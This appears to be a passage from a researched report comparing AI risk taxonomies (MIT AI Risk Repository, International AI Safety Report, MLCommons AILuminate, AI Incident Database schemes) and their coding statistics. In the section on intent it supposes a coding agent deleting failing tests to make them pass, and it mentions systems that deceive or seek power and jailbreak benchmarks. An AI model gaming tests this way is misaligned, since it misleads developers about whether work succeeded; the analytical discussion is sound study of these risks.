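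| An attacker extracts addresses with crafted prompts | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |

The first four rows can all describe the same leak. A developer who searches the database for pre-deployment risks to find out what to fix before release would find only the first two. The fourth row describes the leak most fully, but its timing code is the least informative.

The repository's real entries on loss of privacy are similarly spread across the timing codes: 56% are post-deployment, 13% pre-deployment and 31% "Other". Some of this variation comes from different risks, such as a model inferring a user's private traits from their conversations. But a reader cannot tell from the codes alone whether two entries are coded differently because the risks differ or because the wording does.

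Retraining complicates timing further. If the company trains its next model on users' conversations, that model may memorise an address that someone typed into the current version. It would do so after the current version is deployed but before the next one is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their categories assume separate phases, while developers often deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles.

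### What the distributions count

| Facet | Share of risks in the 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Post-deployment 62%, pre-deployment 13%, other 25% |

The most common combination is a human acting intentionally after deployment (18% of all risks), followed by an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment (14%).

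These shares come from the supplement to the 2026 article, and some figures are inconsistent. The main text gives the human share as 38% in one place and 37% in another, which may be rounding. The supplement calls the 42% for AI a "majority", probably a leftover from the 2024 version, when the figure was 51%. It also reports human-caused risks in 65 of 74 documents, but gives this as 85% instead of 88%. Two of the 74 documents contained no risks that the team could code by cause. The percentages for risks from competition between AI developers fit a total of 20 entries in one table and 21 in another. None of this changes the overall pattern, but differences of one or two percentage points mean little, and in the smallest categories a single entry can shift a share by five points.

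A larger problem is that the percentages measure how often a kind of risk appears in the taxonomies, including repeats. The AI share fell from 51% to 42% after 31 documents were added to the reading list. This fall is not evidence that AI systems were causing a smaller part of the harm.

Counts of mentions can also differ sharply from judgements of severity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, using the repository's 24 subdomains of harm. Competition between developers makes up only 1% of the repository's entries, yet it tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, in a scenario where organisations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over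 $100 billion in losses, within five years. Lack of capability or robustness accounts for 8% of entries, among the largest shares, but did not rank in the top five for severity. Saeri and colleagues caution that their numbers summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts rated subdomains, not causes, so the survey doesn't show, for example, whether pre-deployment risks are worse than post-deployment ones.

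The repository codes 62% of its entries as post-deployment and 13% as pre-deployment. Slattery and colleagues worry that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats from development itself, though they add that the right balance depends on evidence about frequency and severity that they did not collect. Part of the gap may come from the coding. Most people are harmed after a product's release, so a source that describes the harm will usually be coded as post-deployment even if the fault arose in training. For example, 61% of the entries on unfair discrimination are post-deployment and only 16% are pre-deployment, although skewed training data is one of the best-known causes. The 13% figure therefore probably understates how many risks begin before release. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the pre-deployment subset may be especially relevant to organisations concerned with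 safety during development, but an organisation that read only that subset would miss many faults it could have fixed.

### Human or AI

The entity facet assigns risks to human or AI sources, which Slattery and colleagues concede "simplifies the sociotechnical reality" because many risks emerge from interactions between the two. In the hiring case, the company, the model and the recruiters all contribute, but a coder can only record one of them as the cause, or choose "Other" and record none.

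The coding of environmental harm is odder. AI is the entity in 46% of these entries and humans in 29%, even though people decide to build the data centres and train the large models that use the electricity. The sources presumably had sentences such as "training generative models emits greenhouse gases", in which the technology is the grammatical subject, and coders who follow the source's wording will tend to choose AI.

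The choice of entity matters if readers use it to decide who should act. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share of risks through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. This nearly restores the old division between social and technical problems, and it fits the hiring model poorly. Most entries on unfair discrimination have AI as the entity, yet a technical standard for the model would not change the employer's cut-off score. Slattery and colleagues also note, in their advice to developers, that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design, development or governance. The entity code is more useful for recording what a source treats as the cause of a risk than for deciding who should fix it.

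### What "intent" means for an AI system

An intentional risk is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". It is usually clear whose goal this is and who expects the outcome when the entity is human. If the entity is an AI, the goal could be the developers', the user's or the system's own, and the definition doesn't specify which.

The hiring model was trained to reproduce the company's past decisions. Given the company's records, that objective rewards low scores for one group, which makes them predictable. Coders would still call the low scores unintentional, because the company neither wanted nor expected them. Most of the repository's entries on unfair discrimination follow this reading, and 64% are coded as unintentional harm by an AI entity.

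Entries on AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones seem to follow the opposite reading. Of these entries, 51% combine an AI entity with intentional harm, and only 6% combine it with unintentional harm. Developers rarely set out to build a system that works against them, so the intent must usually be the system's. The sources describe systems that deceive people or seek power, and it is natural to call such behaviour "intentional". But this means that, within the same column, intent is judged for some risks by what people wanted and for others by what the system was trying to achieve. Some entries also cover systems that people deliberately program to deceive, where the intention is the programmer's.

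When the team first converted Yampolskiy's pathways into codes, they marked an AI that becomes dangerous independently as unintentional. They later rewrote the definitions of intent because two coders had found them underspecified. The new definitions refer to goals and expectations without requiring a human to have them.

One defence of the wording is that a system can have a goal in a limited, functional sense, without assuming that it has experiences. Suppose a coding agent has to make a set of tests pass, predicts that deleting the failing tests will achieve this, and deletes them. The outcome is expected given the agent's goal but not the developer's, so someone classifying the risk could justify either label. The functional sense works less well for a model that only produces scores, because such a model doesn't choose between actions by predicting their results, and this sense hardly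 applies to a capability. Yet 67% of the entries on dangerous capabilities are classified as intentional harm by an AI. A model that could help design a weapon may never have pursued anything, and Slattery and colleagues note that such abilities can emerge unpredictably in training.

A coder could avoid the ambiguity by recording whose goal the outcome serves, or by using "intentional" only for people and describing an AI system's behaviour in a separate field. Otherwise, the intent facet is most reliable when the entity is human. A security team looking for adversaries can filter for risks that are both human and intentional, which finds 69% of the entries on security vulnerabilities and attacks but only 12% of those on loss of privacy. Most sources for the privacy entries describe unplanned leaks or leave the intent unclear.

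## Classifying a risk by domain of harm

The Domain Taxonomy, the second classification in the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts risks by what goes wrong. It separates a hiring model that scores one group too low from a chatbot that invents a side effect for a medicine, although both fit the code "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". Its seven domains and 24 subdomains cover 1,506 of the repository's 1,725 risks. Slattery and colleagues left the other 219 uncoded, mostly because the source gave too little detail or described something that did not meet their definition of a risk.

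| Domain | Subdomains | Share of coded risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; 1.2 Toxic content; 1.3 Unequal performance between groups | 14% | 70% |
| 2 Privacy and security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy; 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% | 67% |
| 3 Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information; 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 5% | 47% |
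| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance on AI and unsafe use; 5.2 Loss of agency and autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 Power centralisation and unfairly shared benefits; 6.2 Greater inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 Devaluation of human effort; 6.4 Competition between developers or states; 6.5 Governance failure; 6.6 Environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
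| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 Pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.3 Lack of robustness or capability; 7.4 Lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

The table shortens some names and follows the numbering in the 2026 article. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, 4.2 is fraud and 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons, so anyone combining data from the article and the website should match subdomains by name.

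### A scheme that began with language models

The team adapted *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues, because it was highly cited and broader than most. That taxonomy had 20 risks in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The first six domains of the MIT scheme correspond to these areas.

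Weidinger and colleagues also labelled ten of their risks "observed" and ten "anticipated". The Domain Taxonomy has no such label, so a subdomain code doesn't show whether anyone has suffered the harm. The label would have needed regular updating, though. Weidinger and colleagues classed fraud as anticipated in 2022, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated scams and blackmail as well documented.

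One member of the team tried the old categories on 100 risks from the database. Many did not fit, mainly those involving failures and limitations of AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. The team put security with privacy, added competition and governance to the socioeconomic domain, and created a seventh domain for "technical or performance issues". After a second batch of 100, they reworded the labels to cover AI that does more than produce text. The same person then coded the remaining 577 risks, and the team made one more change, separating what a misaligned system does (7.1) from what a system is capable of doing (7.2).

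These revisions produced 23 subdomains. The twenty-fourth, multi-agent risks, came after the first release. In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed adding or removing categories as a stretch goal for the following year, and by December 2025 Version 4 had all 24. The new subdomain closely follows *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which identifies three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Slattery and colleagues cite an example of miscoordination from that work, in which driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although all were trying to clear a path.

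The team coded the 2022 taxonomy, which was the starting framework, as covering 13 of the present 24 subdomains and none of the six in domain 7. Domain 7 has the most entries in the database.

### What each subdomain names

Slattery and colleagues describe the taxonomy as a catalogue of "hazards and harms", and the subdomains vary more than even that phrase suggests. Sorted by what their names and definitions mainly refer to, they fall into roughly these groups:

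| What it names | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| A property of the system | 1.3 unequal performance, 7.2 dangerous capabilities, 7.3 lack of robustness, 7.4 lack of transparency |
| Something the system does | 1.1 unfair discrimination, 3.1 false information, 7.1 pursuing its own goals |
| An interaction between systems | 7.6 multi-agent risks |
| An attack surface, and attacks on it | 2.2 security |
| An act by a person | 4.1 disinformation, 4.2 cyberattacks and weapons, 4.3 fraud |
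| Something that happens to an individual | 1.2 toxic content, 2.1 loss of privacy, 5.1 overreliance, 5.2 loss of agency |
| An effect on society or the environment | 3.2 loss of consensus reality, 6.1 concentrated power, 6.2 inequality, 6.3 devalued human effort, 6.6 environmental harm |
| A condition of institutions | 6.4 competition, 6.5 governance failure |
| How people treat AI systems | 7.5 AI welfare |

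Some of these placements are debatable. Lack of transparency (7.4) is in large part a property of the model, because even experts struggle to interpret a large neural network. But the full description also covers companies that keep their algorithms and data secret. Better methods for interpreting models would not help an auditor if the company denies them access.

Security (2.2) combines weaknesses with the acts that exploit them. Its description includes flaws in graphics processors and programming tools, as well as "jailbreaking", in which a user writes prompts that get around a model's restrictions. In security vocabulary, the flaws are vulnerabilities and jailbreaking is an attack technique, and a defender would record them in different catalogues.

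Unlike the other domains, Domain 4 is defined by cause. A false sentence about a polling station belongs under 3.1 if a chatbot produces it by accident and under 4.1 if a political group uses the chatbot to spread it, even though it misleads voters equally in both cases. The causal codes therefore add little in this domain, where 68% to 77% of the entries in each of the three subdomains are coded as intentional harm by a human entity. They add more to the domain code for power centralisation (6.1), because its entries divide almost evenly between intentional, unintentional and "Other".

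The domain assigned to a risk can depend on which part of the risk the classifier looks at. Autonomous weapons, for example, had their own subdomain in domain 7 in an early version of the taxonomy, as a kind of AI system. They are now under 4.2 because a person usually decides to use them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that such weapons can also fail for lack of robustness and cause unintended harm, which would fit 7.3 better.

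Competition (6.4) and governance failure (6.5) make other harms more likely. For example, a race between developers raises the chance that one of them skips a safety test and releases a faulty system, but any resulting injury belongs to another subdomain. Dangerous capabilities also make other harms more likely. A model's ability to help design a pathogen falls under 7.2, a terrorist's use of that ability under 4.2, and a misaligned system's use of it under 7.1. The definition of 7.2 mentions both uses, but the database has no field that links the three codes.

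### Where the technical line would fall

The taxonomy does not explicitly divide technical from socio-technical risks. Domain 7 comes closest, since the team created it for technical problems, but it also contains AI welfare because the team reasoned that "safety" could include protecting the interests of AI systems from humans. Whether people owe anything to a system that might be sentient is a moral question, and mistreating such a system would not be a software fault.

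Several technical faults are also outside domain 7. An engineer who filtered the database for that domain alone would miss a speech recogniser's higher error rate for some accents (1.3), a stolen model (2.2) and a chatbot's fabricated citations (3.1). A line between technical and social risks would run through at least four domains:

- In domain 1, unequal accuracy is measurable in the model, while misrepresentation depends on what a portrayal means to the people it depicts.
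- In domain 2, a flaw in a processor is technical, while a breach of privacy depends partly on what someone consented to share.
- In domain 3, a tester can count a model's false statements, but the loss of a shared reality is a change in how groups of people relate to each other.
- In domain 7, AI welfare and corporate secrecy are on the social side.

Domains 4, 5 and 6 are mostly social, although environmental harm includes the electricity and rare metals that the hardware needs.

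The scheme does not separate technical from socio-technical risks, but using it to classify other material can reveal that division. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate documents in AGORA, a dataset of AI governance documents, against the 24 subdomains. The five subdomains covered by the most documents are security, governance failure, robustness, privacy and transparency. The five covered by the fewest are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. Apart from governance failure, which governance documents would be expected to discuss, the most covered subdomains are largely matters that a company can check in its own system. Three of the least covered are effects on society or the environment. Because a language model produced the ratings, they are better evidence of this broad pattern than of any single document's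 contents.

### Several domains, one code per facet

Each coded risk has only one level for each causal facet (entity, intent and timing). If two levels apply, as when a source attributes a risk to both the developers and the model, the risk is coded "Other" on that facet. The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. Most of the rest lacked enough information about these facets or did not fit the definition of a risk.

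The domains have no equivalent of "Other", and the team did not design them to exclude one another. A domain describes what goes wrong, so an event in which several things go wrong can fall under several domains. Suppose a criminal takes a recording from a voice assistant that leaks users' data, clones the voice, and phones the speaker's father to persuade him to transfer his savings. The leak is a loss of privacy (2.1) and the phone call is fraud (4.3). If the father later asks a chatbot whether the call was genuine and trusts its wrong answer, that is overreliance (5.1).

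In practice, coders recorded only the most relevant subdomain for each risk, so the shares add up to 100% without any correction for double counting. However, a search for privacy risks would miss a cloned voice that the coder had classified as fraud. Allowing a second code would fix this, but it would mean more work for coders and probably more disagreement between them.

### What the source documents cover

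Slattery and colleagues report that their source documents cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. The average document covers 67% of the seven domains, but covering one subdomain is enough for a document to count as covering the whole domain. For example, a framework that mentions carbon emissions and nothing else about the economy or society counts as covering domain 6.

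Five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents: unfair discrimination (63%), cyberattacks and weapons (60%), privacy and robustness (56% each), and disinformation (51%). AI welfare appears in only two documents (3%) and multi-agent risks in only five (7%).

The figure for multi-agent risks needs two qualifications. First, most of the documents predate the wide use of AI agents, and people writing a framework for a single chatbot had little reason to discuss how agents interact. Even the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduced the work of Hammond and colleagues, said that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged. Second, one of the five documents is the work of Hammond and colleagues, which covers no other subdomain. The team's rules normally exclude documents about a single kind of risk, so this one looks like an exception, perhaps because it divides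 that risk so finely.

The share of documents that mention a risk is a better guide to how widely researchers recognise it than its share of coded entries, because a few frameworks that split a topic into many parts can raise its share of entries considerably. The two measures can differ widely. Multi-agent risks account for 3% of entries, the same as lack of transparency, which appears in 30% of documents. Toxic content has more entries than unfair discrimination (8% against 6%) but appears in about half as many documents.

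### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers. More than 100 experts contributed to it, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition has three categories and eight risks:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks
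- **Malfunctions:** reliability challenges; loss of control
- **Systemic risks:** labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy

Risks can be divided by how the harm comes about. Someone uses a system to do harm, the system malfunctions, or the harm results from very many people using systems that may be working as intended. This division suits policymakers because each category suggests a different first response. A government might ask developers to restrict what malicious users can do, require more testing to prevent malfunctions, and turn to employment policy for job losses, where no single user or model is at fault. The categories are less useful for finding a particular fault, since "reliability" includes invented facts, bad code and misleading advice.

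The list is short partly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did so to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, not because they thought these problems had become less serious. Slattery and colleagues coded the 2025 edition as covering 11 of their 24 subdomains, and would probably count fewer in the 2026 edition. The report is more detailed than the MIT scheme on some topics, though. For example, it treats cyberattacks separately from biological and chemical weapons, whereas the MIT scheme combines them in subdomain 4.2.

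The term "systemic" can be confusing because its meaning varies. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They note that the EU's AI Act uses it for general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would class the same danger as malicious use.

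### Hazard categories for testing chatbots

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, needed categories for a narrower job. Its benchmark AILuminate sends prompts to a chatbot and judges whether each reply is acceptable. *AILuminate* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 hazard categories:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
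- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property, privacy and defamation
- hate and sexual content
- specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law

MLCommons sorts hazards into physical, non-physical and contextual ones. According to the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, physical hazards could cause direct bodily harm, non-physical ones could cause psychological, social or economic damage, and contextual ones depend on the situation. "Hazard" here means a type of content, not a state of the system as in safety engineering.

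The categories have to be concrete enough for someone to write a prompt and for a judge to mark the reply. For each language, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private for official tests. A set of AI models trained as evaluators marks every reply as "violating" or "non-violating" under MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. The need to test each category also limits the list. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented an earlier version with 13 categories but tests for only seven of them. Version 1.0 tests a single prompt and a single reply, so it leaves out hazards that need a longer conversation or repeated interactions. MLCommons gives bias as an example. To find bias in a hiring model, a tester would have to compare many decisions.

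Buyers can easily use the results to compare chatbots, but the results do not show how often real users would come to harm. Most of the grades are relative to a reference system. "Good", for example, means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as that system gives. The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires fewer than 0.1% violating replies.

MLCommons has also kept the type of content separate from the method of attack. Its draft jailbreak benchmark uses the same 12 categories and measures how much worse a system performs when prompts are designed to defeat its safeguards. A tester can therefore report that a model refuses ordinary requests for weapons instructions but provides them when attacked. The MIT scheme would put the attack in subdomain 2.2 and the instructions in 4.2, and a coder would have to choose one.

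Four cases show how much a risk's classification depends on the choice of scheme. The placements follow the published definitions, though a coder could reasonably classify some cases differently.

| Case | Domain Taxonomy | International AI Safety Report 2026 | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model scores one group too low | 1.1 Unfair discrimination | Outside its scope | Excluded |
| A chatbot invents a side effect for a medicine | 3.1 False information | Malfunction: reliability | Specialised advice |
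| A chatbot gives a user a recipe for nerve gas | 4.2 Weapons and mass harm | Malicious use: biological and chemical risks | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Freelance writers lose work to chatbots | 6.2 Inequality and employment, or 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | Systemic: labour market | No category |

Only the Domain Taxonomy covers all four, which is its main advantage. Slattery and colleagues recommend its 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews and audits. A company that used either of the other lists instead could overlook the skewed hiring model.

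## Applying the categories to real incidents

Even a list of possible risks as broad as the Domain Taxonomy doesn't show which of them have hurt anyone. To find out, researchers usually turn to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of news reports about events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report to the database, which opened in November 2020. Editors check each report and file all reports of the same event under one incident number. These numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that some entries cover many similar cases that journalists had gathered into one story, so the entries are not a count of victims.

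### Three sets of labels for one event

Outside groups contribute taxonomies to the database and remain responsible for them. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* currently has three.

| Taxonomy | Main fields | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Whether the event meets a definition of AI harm; sector; basis of any unequal treatment; autonomy of the system; whether it was in use or under test | Two annotators working separately, followed by peer review |
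| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | What the system was for; how it was built; what failed technically | People with technical expertise |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Domain and subdomain; entity; intent; timing | A language model |

Incident 72 is a convenient test case for the categories. Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic caption, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

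The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, begins its classification with the harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm requires an entity that experienced a harm event or issue, and a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of an AI system. The arrest would probably qualify. Annotators also record how independently the system operated. At level 1 nobody oversees it while it works, at level 2 a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 it makes a suggestion and a person decides. They note whether physical objects were involved, whether the report concerned only training data, and whether developers or users were running a test at the time.

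CSET's definition of harm affects how sectors rank. Annotators placed 35 incidents in arts, entertainment and recreation and 28 in transport, but only 19 of the entertainment incidents met the definition, compared with 21 of those in transport. Entertainment therefore had more incidents than transport but fewer AI harms. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped annotating.

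Pittaras and McGregor designed GMF to identify the technical causes of incidents from news reports that give little detail about how a system works (*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*). An annotator first identifies the system's goal, which for incident 72 is translation. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". The annotator uses those cases and expert knowledge of translation software to infer the technology (a neural network) and then the likely failures (limited training data and distributional bias). The annotator supports each label with a passage from the reports and marks it "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is only probable.

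In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 51% of the labels as only "potential". They gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 technical failures. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, which covers more incidents, has the same pattern. Annotators almost never had to guess what a system was for, but in 39 incidents they guessed that the system used a convolutional neural network, a common design for analysing images. The most common "known" failure, found in 68 incidents, is generalisation failure, where a model does badly on cases unlike those it learned from. The method is sensible given how little outsiders can see, though a wrong guess about one incident can influence the labels for later ones with the same goal.

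None of the GMF labels for incident 72 covers the officers' decision to arrest a man based on a machine translation. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add perspectives from ethics, governance and human factors, but the failure field remains technical.

### Codes from a language model

The MIT codes are the only ones that cover most of the database, because a program produces them. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described the original process, which sent two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic:

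1. The model read all the reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms and assigned the MIT domain, subdomain and causal codes.
2. In a separate request, it rated how severe each harm was. This time it saw only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had been leading it astray.

The program also stored a short justification for each decision so that a person could trace mistakes. Mylius had to add CSET's list of harms because the Domain Taxonomy sorts types of risk and has no category for death, injury, financial loss or damage to property. In incident 72, for example, a man was arrested. A coder could choose lack of robustness (7.3), false information (3.1) or, if the software handles Arabic dialects worse than other languages, unequal performance (1.3), but none of these codes would record the arrest.

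The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has codes for 988 incidents. It gives counts for the five largest domains, which leaves 40 incidents for the other two.

| Domain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of coded risks in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% | 16% |
| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% | 14% |
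| 3 Misinformation | 109 | 11% | 5% |
| 2 Privacy and security | 76 | 8% | 13% |
| 5 Human-computer interaction and 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 40 | 4% | 26% |

Domain 7 has the same share in both columns, but its contents are very different. Of its 261 incidents, 253 involve a lack of capability or robustness. Dangerous capabilities, misaligned goals and lack of transparency, which make up much of the domain in the repository, account for at most eight incidents between them.

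Malicious use has a larger share in newer data. An older dashboard in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covered about 1,200 incidents and put 35% of them in domain 4 and 22% in domain 7. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 329 of the 426 incidents in domain 4. Among incidents from 2025 alone, domain 4's share was 57%. The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative still lists the same two domains first and second.

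The causal codes are much more definite for incidents than for the repository. On timing, the model coded 97% of the 988 incidents as post-deployment and 1% as "Other", compared with 62% and 25% in the repository. An incident has a date and usually involves a product people were using, whereas a framework can describe a risk without specifying when it occurs.

Intent is still a problem. The model coded 416 incidents as intentional but listed a human or "Other" as the entity in only 289, so at least 127 intentional incidents must have AI as the entity. Many of these are probably deepfakes, where a person intended the harm and software made the video. A security team that filtered for risks coded as both human and intentional would miss them.

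### How far coders agree

Two people who classify the same incidents will agree on some of them by luck, so the plain percentage of agreement can be misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each label the same 100 incidents, 50 as intentional and 50 as unintentional, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "intentional" for 25% of the incidents (0.5 × 0.5) and "unintentional" for another 25%, so they would have agreed on 50% by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, which here is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A widely used scale classes 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

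The correction matters most when one category dominates, as post-deployment does here. Suppose two coders each mark 97 of 100 incidents as post-deployment and three as pre-deployment, with only one incident marked pre-deployment by both. They agree on 96% of the incidents, but chance alone would produce about 94% agreement (0.97² + 0.03²), so kappa is only 0.31. Their disagreements are concentrated in the unusual cases, which are the reason for having the pre-deployment category.

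As of their 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues had not formally validated the two MIT taxonomies with outside coders. The closest later work is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the language model. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating, and the team compared eight language models' classifications with these labels.

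For ordered ratings, such as severity, the team used a weighted version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on harm severity, which is only "fair", and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. With the original instructions, four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. The models did better on the MIT codes, where all eight comfortably exceeded the reviewers' agreement on entity, intent and timing, and most were close to it on domain. After the team clarified the instructions for the EU risk level, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications.

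This is encouraging, but the standard is lower than it sounds. The models had to match labels that two people had agreed on after discussion, while each reviewer had to match another person's first attempt, including any mistakes. The team also refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final comparison. With ten incidents, changing one label moves agreement on domain by ten percentage points. The initiative plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

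Two pages from the MIT AI Risk Initiative describe the state of validation differently. *How is AI harming us?* says that no systematic validation study is complete. A newer page says that the program agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts do, and that an article will follow. Both pages advise readers to treat trends in the data as indicative.

Other measurements are patchier:

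| What was compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Mylius's spot-checks of severity ratings against a human reader | About 20% of incidents differed by one or two points |
| GPT-4o against the MIT team's manual domain codes, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* | 83% agreement |

If GPT-4o used each of the seven domains about as often as the MIT team did, chance agreement would be about 17%, and the 83% agreement would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.8. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* attributes many of the mismatches to overlap between domains rather than to mistakes. For example, one risk was that a system would be used for a purpose its creators never intended. The MIT team filed it under system safety, and GPT-4o filed it under misuse. Both choices are defensible, so a written rule for such cases would probably improve agreement more than a better model would.

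### What developers warn about

Model cards are the closest thing to a public record of the faults developers expect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* started with 461,181 cards, as of July 2024, from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 64,116 of these, or 14%, had a section on risks. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left the template's request for risk details unanswered, and others only pointed to another model's card. Removing copies left 2,672 cards with distinct text. GPT-4o extracted the risks from these, and the researchers reviewed and merged them into a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

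They then compared these with the MIT repository, which had 967 risks at the time, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Domain | Risks in model cards | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| 3 Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 22% |
| 2 Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
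| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| 5 Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers mostly described faults they could observe in the model, such as errors on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Those two leading domains also cover about half of the recorded incidents, so these warnings were relevant. The largest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents, but developers rarely mentioned them. When they came close, they tended to describe a feature of the model rather than its misuse. For example, one video model's card lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk but doesn't mention that someone could use such a face to defraud people.

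*The AI Model Risk Catalog* also describes researchers as overlooking malicious use, but its numbers support this only weakly. Malicious use accounts for 17% of risks in the repository and 22% of incidents. The difference is larger for socioeconomic and environmental harm, which accounts for 18% of the repository's risks and 4% of incidents. The study describes researchers' attention to these harms as justified, because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news as single events.

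This comparison needs caution. The researchers write that they used all 37,401 mentions of risk, including copies, but the shares they report for the two leading domains are the same as in the catalogue without copies. It is unclear which set the percentages describe, and this matters because 96% of risk sections are exact duplicates. Some of the gap may also come from comparing different kinds of system, since language models made up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while many of the recorded frauds involve fake video or voices. Finally, the incident shares depend on which program classifies the incidents. GPT-4o put 22% of 869 incidents under malicious use, and Mylius's program put 29% of 988 there. Newer incidents could explain much of that difference, but probably not all of it.

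### What went wrong, and who was hurt

Neither the model cards nor the MIT codes show who was harmed. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) added that information by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They took incidents from the AI Incident Database and from AIAAIC, another public collection, and kept the 499 in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

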